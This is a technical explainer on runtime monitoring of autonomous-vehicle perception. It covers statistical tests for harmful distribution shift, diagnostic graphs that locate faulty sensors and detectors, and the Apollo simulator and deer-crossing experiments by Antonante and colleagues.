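One experiment applied the test to small photographs with three levels of artificial fog, using a model that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Only the heaviest fog consistently reduced the share of sets that contained the correct label by more than the tolerance of 5 percentage points. Fog did less harm when the sets were larger. Another experiment altered images of handwritten digits by blurring them, moving the digit or drawing a zigzag over it. Only moving the digit consistently harmed the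 network's performance, although it seems the mildest change to a human eye.

Such tests need time to detect a small increase in errors. With the 8% threshold, a one-off check at 95% confidence would need roughly 30 independent labelled frames if the true error rate were 20%, but about 600 if it were 10%. Bounds that stay valid under continuous checking usually need more frames. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly concludes that its own method has a longer expected delay when the increase in loss is smaller.

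How a test averages errors over time also affects how quickly it detects a change. For conditions that keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) use the *running risk*, the average expected loss over all examples so far. Suppose a car records 9,000 frames in clear weather, five minutes at 30 frames a second, with an error rate of 2%. It then enters fog, where the error rate is 20%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points above the clear-weather rate, the running risk must exceed 7% to trigger an alarm. That takes nearly 3,500 foggy frames, or almost two minutes, even if the monitor has the exact error rates.

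Starting a new test at every time step avoids this dilution, because one of the tests begins just as the fog does, but it weakens the guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result that the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ observations. With δ = 1%, that minimum is 100 observations, or about three seconds of video, so a car would need a far smaller δ.

The biggest obstacle is that these tests need true labels. People could label recorded frames later, so the tests suit a company reviewing its fleet's recordings better than a monitor inside the car.

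Some tests need no labels because they measure disagreement between models. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes an earlier one, Detectron. It trains a second model, called a critic, to disagree with the deployed model on the new data but still agree with it on familiar data. If the critic can disagree much more often on the new data than it could on a fresh sample of familiar data, the training data left many of the answers undetermined, and Detectron reports a harmful shift.

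Nguyen and colleagues avoid training a critic on the new data. Their method, D3M, learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the network's last layer and draws K alternative sets of predictions from it. For a batch of *m* inputs, it finds the set that differs most often from the deployed model's own labels:

φ = max_k (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

Here ȳᵢ is the deployed model's label for input *i*, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the label in the k-th set, and the bracket equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. D3M computes φ for many familiar batches beforehand. If only 10% of those values exceeded 0.18, a new batch with 12 disagreements among 50 inputs (φ = 0.24) would trigger an alarm.

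Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images that closely resembles the CIFAR-10 test set but that classifiers label less accurately. With batches of 50 images, D3M detected the loss of performance in 74% of trials and Detectron in 83%. A test based on the relative Mahalanobis distance detected it in only 4%, below the permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. The new images reduced accuracy even though they were almost entirely familiar by that test's measure. On hospital records from successive years, where the model's performance barely changed, D3M raised few false alarms.

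D3M was less reliable on smaller batches. With 10 images from CIFAR-10.1, it detected the loss in 40% of trials, and on a heart-disease dataset the results varied widely between runs. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and it would probably miss a case in which every set of predictions gives the same wrong answer. The experiments also tested classifiers on separately sampled inputs, whereas a car's camera records consecutive frames, and fifty consecutive frames of one street are far less informative than fifty independent ones.

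### From a population to a single frame

Knowing whether a shift is harmful overall is not enough to determine whether the output for a particular frame is wrong. If fog raises the error rate to 20%, the shift is harmful, but four out of five outputs are still correct. A car that discarded every foggy frame would lose four correct outputs for each error it avoided. In benign conditions with an error rate of 2%, a perception system processing 30 frames a second would still produce an average of 36 wrong outputs a minute.

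A frame also belongs to many populations at once. Suppose the module is wrong on 20% of foggy frames overall, but on 3% of those in which the nearest object is a car within 20 metres and on 60% of those with a pedestrian more than 50 metres away. A test on all foggy frames reports a harmful shift, although the output for a frame with a car close ahead is very likely to be right. Narrower groups give more relevant error rates but contain fewer labelled examples, and even a narrow group's error rate does not show whether the output for the current frame is wrong. To determine that, the monitor needs evidence about that specific output, such as a lidar return where the camera module reports an empty lane.

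An average can hide serious errors too. Suppose that 1% of frames show a pedestrian in the car's path, and that the module's miss rate on those frames rises from 5% to 60% at dusk. If nothing else changes, the overall error rate rises by only 0.55 percentage points, so a test with a tolerance of 5 points correctly classifies the shift as benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the user choose any bounded loss, so engineers could count only missed pedestrians. But they would have to decide this beforehand, and the test would need labelled frames from the rare 1%.

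## What is a diagnostic graph, and how does it locate a fault?

Suppose the lidar module reports a cyclist in a lane that the camera module reports as empty. The disagreement is evidence of a perception error in this frame, but it doesn't show whether the camera module missed a cyclist or the lidar module detected one that wasn't there. Another comparison, with radar for example, might show which module was wrong. A diagnostic graph combines many such checks with information about how the modules depend on each other, so that an algorithm can work out which faults would explain all the results.

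### Failure modes, tests and relations

Antonante and colleagues start from a map of the perception system that shows which module produces each output and which modules use it. Their small system has two detectors and a fusion module. Each of these three modules and each of the three obstacle lists has one failure mode, which equals 1 when active and 0 when inactive.

| Failure mode | Belongs to | Meaning when active |
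|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Lidar detector | Out-of-distribution sample |
| f₂ | Camera detector | Out-of-distribution sample |
| f₃ | Fusion module | Wrong matching of obstacles |
| f₄ | Lidar list | Misdetection, such as a missing obstacle |
| f₅ | Camera list | Misdetection |
| f₆ | Fused list | Misdetection |

A diagnostic graph represents modules and outputs separately because a moving car has to detect which outputs are unreliable, while a designer looking for weak components or a regulator investigating a crash wants to know which module failed. Outputs are also easier to check, since a monitor can compare two obstacle lists directly but can rarely measure whether a neural network is failing. The framework therefore needs no knowledge of the algorithm inside each module.

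A *diagnostic test* returns PASS or FAIL, and its *scope* is the set of failure modes it checks. The small system has two tests. One compares the lidar list with the camera list, so its scope is f₄ and f₅. The other compares the camera list with the fused list, so its scope is f₅ and f₆. The outcomes of both tests at one moment form the *syndrome*. Suppose the camera detector misses a cyclist, but the lidar detector finds him and the fusion module keeps him. Both tests then return FAIL, so the syndrome is (FAIL, FAIL).

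*A priori relations* express what engineers know about the system before any test runs. For example, if the camera list is wrong, the camera detector must have an active failure mode. Two failure modes can also exclude each other, as "too many outliers" and "not enough features" do in a module that estimates the car's motion from lidar. Other relations are probabilistic. Errors in the camera and lidar lists, for instance, may make a fusion error more likely but not certain.

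The diagnostic graph has a node for each failure mode and a node for each relation, which can come from a test or from prior knowledge. Lines connect each relation to every failure mode it involves. In the small system, f₅ is connected to both tests, while f₄ and f₆ are each connected to only one. A wrong camera list should therefore make both tests fail, while a wrong lidar list should make only one fail.

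Tests don't have to be comparisons. In a second example, a neural network picks out recognisable points in successive lidar scans, and a registration module aligns the scans to calculate how far the car has moved. One test counts the points and fails if there are too few. Another fails if the calculated movement is more than the car could physically make. A third counts the points that line up after the alignment. Some registration algorithms also produce a mathematical certificate that their solution is optimal. Most of these tests have a single failure mode in their scope, so a FAIL from a reliable test identifies the fault directly.

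Engineers have to list the failure modes beforehand, usually through a hazard analysis. Antonante and colleagues point out that the list can always include an "unknown failure mode". This makes the list formally complete, but an unknown failure still goes undetected unless some test reacts to it.

### From processors to perception modules

The method grew out of research on multiprocessor computers. In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien considered processors that all perform the same computation and test one another. A healthy processor reports correct test results, but a faulty one may report any result. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) explains this model with five processors in a ring, where 1 tests 2, 2 tests 3, and so on until 5 tests 1. If only processor 1 is faulty, the test by processor 5 fails, the tests by 2, 3 and 4 pass,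 and the test by 1 may pass or fail. No other single fault produces this pattern of results, called the syndrome, so it identifies processor 1 as the faulty one.

If two processors in the ring are faulty, the test results may not show which two. Suppose processor 2 reports a fault in 3, processor 5 reports a fault in 1, and the other three tests pass. The faulty pair could be 1 and 3. It could also be 1 and 2, if processor 1 wrongly passed 2 and processor 2 wrongly failed a healthy 3.

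A graph is *t-diagnosable* if every syndrome identifies all the faulty processors, as long as there are at most *t* of them. The ring is 1-diagnosable. A t-diagnosable graph must have at least 2t + 1 processors, so that the healthy ones are in the majority, and at least *t* others must test each processor. Sufficiently large groups of processors must also test enough processors outside the group.

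The modules of a perception system do different jobs, so they can't test each other just by checking that their answers match. In the 2020 paper, Antonante and colleagues instead use checks suited to each pair of modules. A module that estimates motion from camera images can reject an image that is too dark, and a map module can reject a GPS position that lies in water. The paper's graph has 11 modules that together estimate the car's position. At least two other modules test each one, but the graph does not meet the condition on groups for two faults, so it is only 1-diagnosable.

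They also added tests across time. A car moves continuously, so its estimated positions a hundredth of a second apart should be close together. In the part of the system that runs 100 times a second, linking three successive instants raised the diagnosability from 1 to 3. This gain is smaller than it sounds because each module now appears in the graph three times, once per instant, so a module that stays faulty throughout counts as three faults.

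The 2022 framework also allows several failure modes per module, tests that involve any number of them, and tests that give wrong results with some probability.

### Test models

The meaning of a test result depends on how the test behaves when something in its scope is wrong. The table shows four models of the comparison between the lidar and camera lists.

| Model | Both lists right | One list wrong | Both lists wrong |
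|---|---|---|---|
| OR | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| Weak-OR | PASS | FAIL | PASS or FAIL |
| Weaker-OR | PASS | PASS or FAIL | PASS or FAIL |
| Noisy-OR | A probability of each | A probability of each | A probability of each |

An OR test is hard to build because two classifiers trained on similar data may both label a scooter a bicycle, and a comparison of their labels will then pass. The Weak-OR model accounts for this by allowing either result when every failure mode in the test's scope is active. The model's formula in the 2022 preprint swaps PASS and FAIL in the other two cases. This is presumably a misprint, since the explanation beneath the formula contradicts it.

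If a Weaker-OR test returns FAIL, something in its scope is wrong, but the test can also return PASS when there is a fault. Antonante and colleagues consider this the easiest model to implement. A test that compares obstacle counts from the camera and lidar is a plausible example. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian and also reports a bin that isn't there, the counts still agree and the test passes.

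All three of these models assume that a test never fails when everything in its scope is right. The Noisy-OR model drops this assumption. Each failure mode *i* has a detection probability p_d,i, which applies when it is active, and a false-alarm probability p_a,i, which applies when it is inactive. The test passes with probability

P(PASS | f) = ∏ᵢ (1 − p_d,i)^(fᵢ) · (1 − p_a,i)^(1−fᵢ)

where the product covers the failure modes in the scope. Suppose p_d is 0.9 and p_a is 0.02 for both lists. If both lists are right, the test passes with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.04. If only the camera list is wrong, it passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. If both are wrong, it passes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

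The last number reflects a weakness of the model. In a Noisy-OR test, a second active failure mode makes a PASS less likely, as long as the test detects faults more often than it raises false alarms. But when the camera and lidar detectors miss the same cyclist, their lists agree, and a PASS becomes more likely. The framework also permits a table with a separate probability for every combination of failure modes, which could represent this. However, for a scope of *n* failure modes, the table needs 2ⁿ entries, while Noisy-OR needs 2*n* parameters, and estimating the entries for rare combinations would require recordings of those combinations.

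### The smallest explanation

Given a syndrome, the deterministic method looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that is consistent with every test result and every a priori relation:

minimise Σᵢ fᵢ, subject to all relations in the graph

Suppose that in the small system a module fails exactly when its output is wrong, the fusion module can work correctly on wrong inputs, and both tests are OR tests. There are then eight possible combinations of right and wrong lists but only four possible syndromes.

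| Lidar–camera test | Camera–fused test | Lists that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | PASS | None |
| FAIL | PASS | Lidar |
| PASS | FAIL | Fused |
| FAIL | FAIL | Camera; lidar and camera; camera and fused; lidar and fused; all three |

Only the last syndrome is ambiguous. Its smallest explanation is a wrong camera list, which makes two failure modes active, f₅ for the list and f₂ for the detector. The other four explanations each require at least four active failure modes. The method therefore identifies the missed cyclist correctly.

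Antonante and colleagues assumed Weaker-OR tests in their experiments. With these tests, a FAIL means that at least one failure mode in the test's scope is active, but a PASS doesn't rule out any failure mode. The syndrome (FAIL, PASS) then has two equally small explanations, a wrong lidar list or a wrong camera list, since the second test's PASS can't rule out a camera fault.

The rule that a wrong output implies a failing module also becomes an inequality. The number of active failure modes in the module must be at least the fraction of its output's failure modes that are active. If two of an output's three failure modes are active, the module must have at least 2/3 of an active failure mode, which in whole numbers means at least one. A standard integer-programming solver can then find the minimum. Such problems are hard in general, but a perception system has only tens or hundreds of failure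 modes, so the solver is fast in practice.

Choosing the smallest set makes sense if faults are rare, independent and about equally probable. Fog can violate all three conditions by degrading the camera and lidar detectors at the same time. Two faults with a common cause may then be more probable than one unrelated fault, but the method will still choose the single fault.

### The most probable explanation

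The probabilistic method replaces this preference for small sets with probabilities. It turns the diagnostic graph into a *factor graph*, which expresses the probability of a fault state **f**, given the syndrome **z**, as a product of one factor per relation:

P(**f** | **z**) = (1/Z) · ∏ₖ P(zₖ | **f**) · ∏ⱼ φⱼ(**f**)

The first product covers the tests, the second covers the a priori relations φⱼ, and Z makes the probabilities of all fault states add up to 1. The algorithm returns the most probable state.

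Suppose the camera list is wrong on 10% of frames and the lidar and fused lists on 4% each, independently. Suppose also that both tests follow the Noisy-OR model with the numbers above. Given the syndrome (FAIL, FAIL), the probability that only the camera list is wrong is 86%. This agrees with the smallest explanation, but the factor graph also shows how strong the evidence is.

For the syndrome (FAIL, PASS), the most probable state is that nothing is wrong and the failed test was a false alarm, with a probability of 45%. The probability that only the lidar list is wrong is 43%, and the probability that only the camera list is wrong is 12%. The algorithm would therefore report no fault, although the probability that something is wrong is 55%. A monitor that only has to decide whether to raise an alarm should add up the probabilities of all the faulty states instead of choosing the most probable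 state.

Antonante and colleagues learned the graph's probabilities from examples with known faults. Their method adjusts the parameters until the true fault state scores higher than the alternatives. The target margin depends on how many failure modes an alternative gets wrong. To find the most probable state, they used *belief propagation*, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly update each other's estimates. It gives the exact answer if the graph has no loops. Comparisons among three or more sensors create loops, which make the answer approximate, though usually still good.

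They also trained *graph neural networks*, which pass learned vectors along the lines of the graph and then classify each failure mode as active or inactive. These networks need no explicit test model, so in principle they could learn that agreement between two detectors is weak evidence, but only if the training data include enough errors that both detectors make.

### How many faults the tests can separate

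Antonante and colleagues call a perception system's diagnostic graph *κ-diagnosable* if all active failure modes can be correctly identified from any syndrome, provided that no more than κ are active. This is possible only if two different sets of up to κ active failure modes never produce the same syndrome. The small system with OR tests is 2-diagnosable. Each wrong list activates two failure modes, one of its own and one in its module, so at most one list can be wrong if no more than two failure modes are active. The three lists have different syndromes when only one is wrong, so the fault can be identified.

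If every test follows the Weak-OR model and compares exactly two failure modes, engineers can determine the diagnosability κ from the structure of the graph, using conditions like those for processors. κ cannot exceed (N − 1)/2, where N is the number of failure modes, or the number of tests that involve the least-tested failure mode. A third condition concerns groups of failure modes. Combining several graphs over time never reduces diagnosability below that of the least diagnosable graph among them.

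Antonante and colleagues tested the theory on a random graph with ten failure modes and a diagnosability κ of 4, trying every fault set and every syndrome. The deterministic method made no mistakes with fewer than four active failure modes. With more, it misdiagnosed fewer than two of the ten failure modes on average. A diagnosis can therefore still be correct when more than κ failure modes are active, although this is no longer guaranteed.

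### The Apollo experiment

To test the framework on realistic software, Antonante and colleagues ran Baidu's Apollo 7, an open-source self-driving system, in the LGSVL driving simulator. They monitored the camera and lidar detectors, which are neural networks, as well as the radar detector and the fusion module. Each module produces a list of obstacles, which has three failure modes. *Misdetection* means the list omits a real obstacle or contains a false one, *misposition* means an obstacle is more than 2.5 metres from its true place, and *misclassification* means an obstacle has the wrong class. Each module also has one failure mode of its own, so the graph has 16 failure modes in total.

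The four lists form six pairs, and each pair has three tests, one for each kind of error, for a total of 18. Each test covers only obstacles that both sensors should be able to see and that lie within five metres of a drivable lane. The misdetection test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles. The other two tests match each obstacle in one list with a nearby obstacle in the other. One fails if two matched obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart, and the other fails if their classes differ.

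According to Antonante and colleagues, this graph is 5-diagnosable with OR tests, 3-diagnosable with Weak-OR tests and 0-diagnosable with Weaker-OR tests. These numbers are easier to interpret in terms of wrong lists, each of which activates at least two failure modes, its own and its module's.

With OR tests, if two lists have misdetections, five of the six comparisons fail, and the one that passes shows that the other two lists have none. If three lists have misdetections, all six comparisons fail, whichever three they are. This requires at least six active failure modes, so the guarantee covers at most five.

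Suppose the tests are Weak-OR, and the camera and lidar detectors miss the same pedestrian while the radar and fused lists both include her. The camera and lidar lists agree, as do the radar and fused lists, but all four comparisons between the two pairs fail. The syndrome would be the same if the radar and fused lists contained a pedestrian who wasn't there. Each explanation involves four active failure modes, so the guarantee covers at most three, which is enough for only one faulty detector at a time. With Weaker-OR tests, there is no guarantee, because every test might pass even when one list is wrong.

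The experiment used ten scenarios, including a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck, a cyclist at an intersection and two turkeys on the road. The team varied the time of day and added rain and fog. They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds and collected 1,650 diagnostic graphs with their syndromes, using 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing. To label the true faults, they compared each module's list with the simulator's record of the actual obstacles, using the same three kinds of test. They labelled a module as failing whenever its list had an active failure mode.

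They compared the methods with two simple baselines. The plain baseline marks every failure mode in the scope of a failed test as active. The ranked baseline marks only those of the less reliable module, using a fixed order: radar, fusion, lidar, camera. The table gives accuracy in per cent. *Identification* is the share of individual failure modes that a method judged correctly, and *detection* is how often it judged correctly whether any fault was present.

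| Method | Identification, all | Identification, outputs | Identification, modules | Detection, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30 | 96.72 | 83.03 | 76.67 |
| Best graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 92.84 | 96.46 | 81.97 | 76.67 |
| Ranked baseline | 92.39 | 94.65 | 85.61 | 89.09 |
| Smallest fault set | 91.06 | 93.69 | 83.18 | 89.09 |
| Plain baseline | 84.85 | 89.09 | 72.12 | 89.09 |

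The factor graph identified faults most accurately. The preprint's text gives the graph's overall accuracy as 96.72%, but the results table lists that figure for outputs. The graph beat the ranked baseline by less than one percentage point overall, and the baseline was better at identifying faulty modules. Most of the achievable accuracy therefore came from the tests and a rough idea of which sensor to trust, and probabilistic inference contributed less.

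Accuracy also makes all the methods look better than they are, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. The factor graph had a precision of 85.22% and a recall of 67.12%. These rates and its accuracy on outputs would fit a test set in which 146 of the 1,980 output failure modes were active, and the factor graph found 98 of them and raised 17 false alarms. If so, a monitor that never reported a fault would have had an accuracy of 92.6% on outputs, close to the 93.69% of the smallest-set method. Antonante and colleagues think the smallest-set method performed poorly because it ignores PASS results.

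The results for modules are harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, the factor graph made 65 mistakes about outputs and 112 about modules, although there were three times as many output failure modes to judge. The team assigned the labels so that a module's state follows entirely from the state of its list. If they had marked a module as failing whenever the factor graph found a fault in its list, they would have made at most 65 mistakes about modules, since each would require a mistake about the list. The factor graph apparently learned too loose a relation between modules and outputs.

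For fault detection alone, both baselines reached 89.09%, against 76.67% for the factor graph. Antonante and colleagues explain that the baselines report a fault as soon as one test fails, whereas the factor graph may treat the failed test as a false alarm, as in the example with the syndrome (FAIL, PASS). But the 76.67% is an average of 88.48% for outputs and 64.85% for modules. For outputs, the factor graph differed from the baselines by only one test graph in 165, so most of the gap comes from modules. Antonante and colleagues recommend factor graphs for identification and a simple baseline for detection.

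Combining two successive graphs into a temporal graph, with added tests between them, improved the factor graph's overall accuracy only slightly, to 93.60%. The best precision for outputs rose more, from about 90% to 97%. The factor graph was fast, averaging 0.79 milliseconds on single graphs and 2.53 milliseconds on temporal ones.

These results may not carry over to new roads. The training and test graphs came from the same ten scenarios, and some may have been recorded only 0.3 seconds apart. In total, 1,650 graphs at that interval amount to little more than eight minutes of driving. To bound the average number of mistakes on future data, Antonante and colleagues add a margin to the average measured on *n* recorded graphs:

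margin = N · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Here N is the number of failure modes and 1 − δ is the confidence. With 16 failure modes, 165 graphs and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.7 mistakes per graph. Adding this to the factor graph's measured average of about 1.1 gives a bound of 2.8. The bound assumes that the graphs are independent and that future faults follow the same distribution, so it would not apply to a road with new kinds of obstacles.

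### A deer on the road

Antonante and colleagues also tested the probabilistic monitor on a scenario they had not used for training, in which a deer crosses a straight road in front of the car. At first the radar detector reports the deer, but the camera detector does not, and the deer is outside the lidar's field of view. The comparison between camera and radar fails, and the monitor correctly identifies a misdetection in the camera list 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop.

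As the car gets closer, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. The lidar detector misses it too. The camera and lidar lists now both show an empty road, so every applicable test passes and the alarm stops while the car continues towards the deer. The alarm returns only when the deer comes back into the radar's view.

During the gap the monitor had three sensors, but only two covered the deer, and both of their detectors were wrong in the same way. A better inference algorithm couldn't have recovered the missing evidence from that syndrome. The small system's hypothetical probabilities show how completely agreement can hide a shared miss. After the syndrome (PASS, PASS), the factor graph puts the probability that all three lists are wrong at about 2 in 100 million. If all three lists missed the same object on one frame in 200, and the tests passed as often on those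 frames as on sound ones, the true probability would be about 0.6%. The factor graph's estimate would be too low by a factor of several hundred thousand because it treats the errors as independent and gives a test a lower chance of passing when both lists are wrong.

Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that uses earlier detections. An obstacle that has left a sensor's field of view is unlikely to have disappeared, so the monitor could predict its position and fail any obstacle list that omits it. This test would have caught the deer's omission, because the radar had already detected the deer. It would not help with an object that no detector had ever reported.

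The team repeated the scenario ten times in sunlight, at twilight and at night, with fog and rain in some runs. The alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and the car, at an average speed of 6.16 metres per second, needed 1.03 seconds to stop. Identification accuracy averaged 93.75%, equivalent to 15 of the 16 failure modes. The monitor raised no false alarms, but ten runs are too few to establish a low rate. Even if a quarter of all runs produced a false alarm, ten runs would pass without one about 6% of the time. The stopping times leave out any delay between the alarm and the start of braking, and the experiment didn't test what the car should do in response.

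### Later work

The MIT thesis *Reliable Robotic Perception* extends this research to *task-aware* monitoring, which uses a perception system's diagnostic information while accounting for both safety and driving performance.

In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) object that diagnostic graphs rely on redundant sensors, which can be expensive. Their method instead predicts what each test should show under each possible fault, given the robot's estimated position and movement. It then compares the predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault. For example, a camera pointed at a detailed surface should find many recognisable points. A low count could mean that the lens is damaged or that the surface is less detailed than expected.

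The robot can also move to tell such explanations apart. If it turns the camera towards another detailed surface and the count recovers, the lens is probably fine. Han and colleagues choose the movement for which the predicted test results differ most between faults, with a penalty for straying from the planned path. They demonstrate the method on a space robot that adjusts its orientation while navigating by camera. A car in traffic has much less freedom to turn to diagnose a fault, but it could still use the predictions without changing course.

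The method requires data on how the tests behave under each fault, which engineers can collect by creating the faults in a controlled environment. It also assumes that only one fault is active at a time, which excludes the deer scenario, where the camera and lidar detectors failed together. The objection about redundancy applies mainly to comparison tests, since a diagnostic graph can also include tests of a single output, such as a count of recognisable points.

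A 2026 study of a different problem bears on whether the exact form of a Noisy-OR matters. Roy, Aggarwal and Yin (2026), in *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention*, estimate the probability b_f that a camera has a fault and the probability b_c that other software is overloading the robot's processor. They combine the two to decide whether to switch to a faster but less accurate detector:

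p = 1 − (1 − b_c)(1 − κ·b_f)

The constant κ, unrelated to diagnosability, sets how strongly a camera fault counts as a sign of overload. With b_c = 0.2, b_f = 0.9 and κ = 0.8, the combined probability of overload is 0.78. When Roy and colleagues made overload coincide with camera faults, this formula reduced missed deadlines by 1.1 to 9.4 percentage points compared with a rule that used b_c alone. But a simple rule that assumed overload whenever b_f exceeded 0.5 did equally well, to within half a percentage point.

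They also looked for a natural link between camera faults and overload in eight recorded drives in bad weather, but none of the 24 tests confirmed one. In both this study and the Apollo experiment, a simple rule matched the probabilistic model or came close. A developer should therefore compare a factor graph with such a rule, on recordings that include shared misses, before relying on the graph's probabilities.

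## How can an out-of-distribution score enter a diagnostic graph?

A diagnostic graph can include any check that returns PASS or FAIL and tests for known failure modes. Antonante and colleagues note that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector becomes such a check once it has a threshold. For example, a detector based on epistemic uncertainty, such as the curvature-based one by Sharma and colleagues, can return FAIL when the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. This tests for a single failure mode of the module, called "out-of-distribution sample". In Antonante and colleagues' small system, a score for the camera image would test only for f₂, the camera detector's failure mode.

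With one failure mode in the scope, the Noisy-OR model reduces to two numbers, the detection probability p_d and the false-alarm probability p_a. If the detector flags 90% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones, p_d is 0.9 and p_a is 0.05. Both values depend on what it means for f₂ to be active.

### A failure mode with two meanings

Antonante and colleagues define an "out-of-distribution sample" as a case where the code has run successfully but "the resulting detection is expected to be incorrect". This defines a type of input by its expected output, and so assumes, often falsely, that an unfamiliar input leads to a wrong output.

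One of the paper's suggested a priori relations makes the assumption strict: if a module's "out-of-distribution sample" mode is active, at least one failure mode of its output is active too. The link is looser in the paper's example of a network that picks out recognisable points in lidar scans, where an unfamiliar scan only "potentially" leads to too few points or too many outliers.

Their experiments with the Apollo driving software use the reverse relation, in which a wrong obstacle list implies a failing module. Because the team labelled a module as failing exactly when its list was wrong, both relations held in every graph, and the data could not show which is better. Under this labelling, the failure mode "out-of-distribution sample" would be active if the camera detector misplaced an ordinary parked car by three metres at noon, but inactive if it correctly reported the two turkeys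 in another scenario.

The camera network was trained on the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings of real streets, but the experiments used images from a simulator. Probably every one of those images was out of distribution in the usual sense, which makes the label even harder to take literally. The results for the camera and lidar modules therefore show how well the methods recognised wrong lists, not unfamiliar inputs.

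Each of the 18 diagnostic tests compares two obstacle lists, so none is an OOD detector. In their conclusion, Antonante and colleagues call for more advanced tests and plan to add a measure of risk. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) addresses risk. A search for later work found no diagnostic graph that includes an OOD detector.

### The same alarm under two relations

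If the camera score returns FAIL in the small system but the camera list agrees with both the lidar list and the fused list, the smallest explanation depends on the a priori relation and on the model of the comparison tests.

| Model of the comparisons | Unfamiliar input implies wrong list | Wrong list implies failing module |
|---|---|---|
| OR | No consistent explanation | Camera module fails, no list wrong |
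| Weak-OR | All three lists wrong | Camera module fails, no list wrong |
| Weaker-OR | Camera list wrong | Camera module fails, no list wrong |

The middle column follows from the strict implication, under which a FAIL from the score means the camera list is wrong. An OR comparison can't pass if either list is wrong, so the constraints contradict each other. A Weak-OR comparison can pass only if both lists are right or both are wrong, so the lidar and fused lists must also be wrong. A single false alarm would then make the algorithm reject every obstacle list in the car.

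The deterministic models also don't allow for false alarms, but a detector set to accept 95% of familiar frames raises false alarms on the other 5%. In the hypothetical drive of 10,000 frames, the strict implication would lead to a diagnosis of an output fault after each of the 925 alarms, and about 825 of these diagnoses would be wrong. A probabilistic graph can allow for false alarms, but the implication still distorts its result. About half of the alarms fall on unfamiliar frames, so the graph would put the probability of a wrong output after an alarm at about 50% instead of the correct 11%.

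The reverse relation avoids this error and still lets the alarm help locate a fault. Suppose the lidar–camera comparison fails, the camera–fused comparison passes, and both are Weaker-OR tests. Without an OOD score, a wrong camera list and a wrong lidar list explain these results with the same number of active modes. If the camera score raises an alarm, the camera module's mode is active in both explanations. A wrong camera list then requires one more active mode, while a wrong lidar list requires two, so the algorithm attributes the failure to the camera.

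This is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the algorithm's choice suggests. In the hypothetical drive, the detector raises an alarm on 34% of wrong camera outputs and 8.5% of correct ones. If exactly one of the camera and the lidar were wrong, each with equal probability, an alarm would mean an 80% probability that it was the camera, assuming lidar errors don't affect the alarm. The algorithm would also report a failing camera module at every alarm, even when all the lists are correct.

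### Separate nodes for input and output

A possible repair, constructed here and not taken from a published monitor, is to give the two meanings separate nodes. Let *u* equal 1 when the input is unfamiliar, and *w* equal 1 when the output is wrong. The OOD detector tests *u*, comparisons with other sensors test *w*, and a probability joins the two nodes:

P(u = 1) = 0.05

P(w = 1 | u = 1) = 0.20

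P(w = 1 | u = 0) = 0.02

These shares come from the 10,000-frame example. The strict implication would replace 0.20 with 1. In the framework of Antonante and colleagues, an a priori relation can already return a likelihood instead of a yes or no, so this change doesn't require a new kind of graph.

Dario and colleagues draw a matching distinction between monitors of unfamiliar inputs and monitors of model errors. But they connect their monitors in series and reject an image as soon as any monitor raises an alarm. A diagnostic graph can instead treat a passing test as evidence against an alarm.

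Suppose the second test compares the output of the camera perception system with that of a redundant lidar system, as *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) proposes. In this example, the comparison fails on 80% of wrong camera outputs and 5% of right ones, whether or not the frame is unfamiliar. The 5% includes cases where the lidar is at fault, so the graph doesn't need a separate lidar node for this calculation.

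Of the 925 alarms, 99.5 fall on wrong outputs and 825.5 on right ones. The comparison also fails on 79.6 of those wrong outputs and 41.3 of those right ones, so the probability of an error given both an alarm and a failed comparison is 79.6/120.9, or 66%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| OOD detector | Comparison | Frames | Wrong outputs | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
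| Alarm | FAIL | 121 | 80 | 66% |
| Alarm | PASS | 804 | 20 | 2.5% |
| No alarm | FAIL | 597 | 152 | 26% |
| No alarm | PASS | 8,478 | 38 | 0.4% |

The comparison provides most of the evidence. A FAIL without an alarm raises the probability of an error to 26%, and an alarm raises it further to 66%. If the comparison passes despite an alarm, the probability of an error is 2.5%, slightly below the 2.9% for an average frame, but the probability that the input is unfamiliar is still 45%. The graph can therefore show that the output is probably right even though the frame may lie outside the conditions in which engineers tested the module.

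A graph with only the node *w* could produce the same four probabilities. In that graph, the OOD detector would be a poor test for wrong outputs, with a detection probability of 34% and a false-alarm probability of 8.5%. A learning algorithm would learn roughly these numbers from labels that mark only wrong outputs, like those in the Apollo experiment.

These two numbers change with the share of unfamiliar frames, however, even if the detector and the perception module stay the same. Suppose the car enters an area where half of the frames are unfamiliar. The detector now flags 82% of wrong outputs and 43% of right ones, and the probability of an error after an alarm rises from 11% to 19%. The one-node graph would still report 11%. The two-node graph only needs a new value for P(u = 1), which the monitor can estimate from the recent alarm rate:

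P(u = 1) = (alarm rate − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

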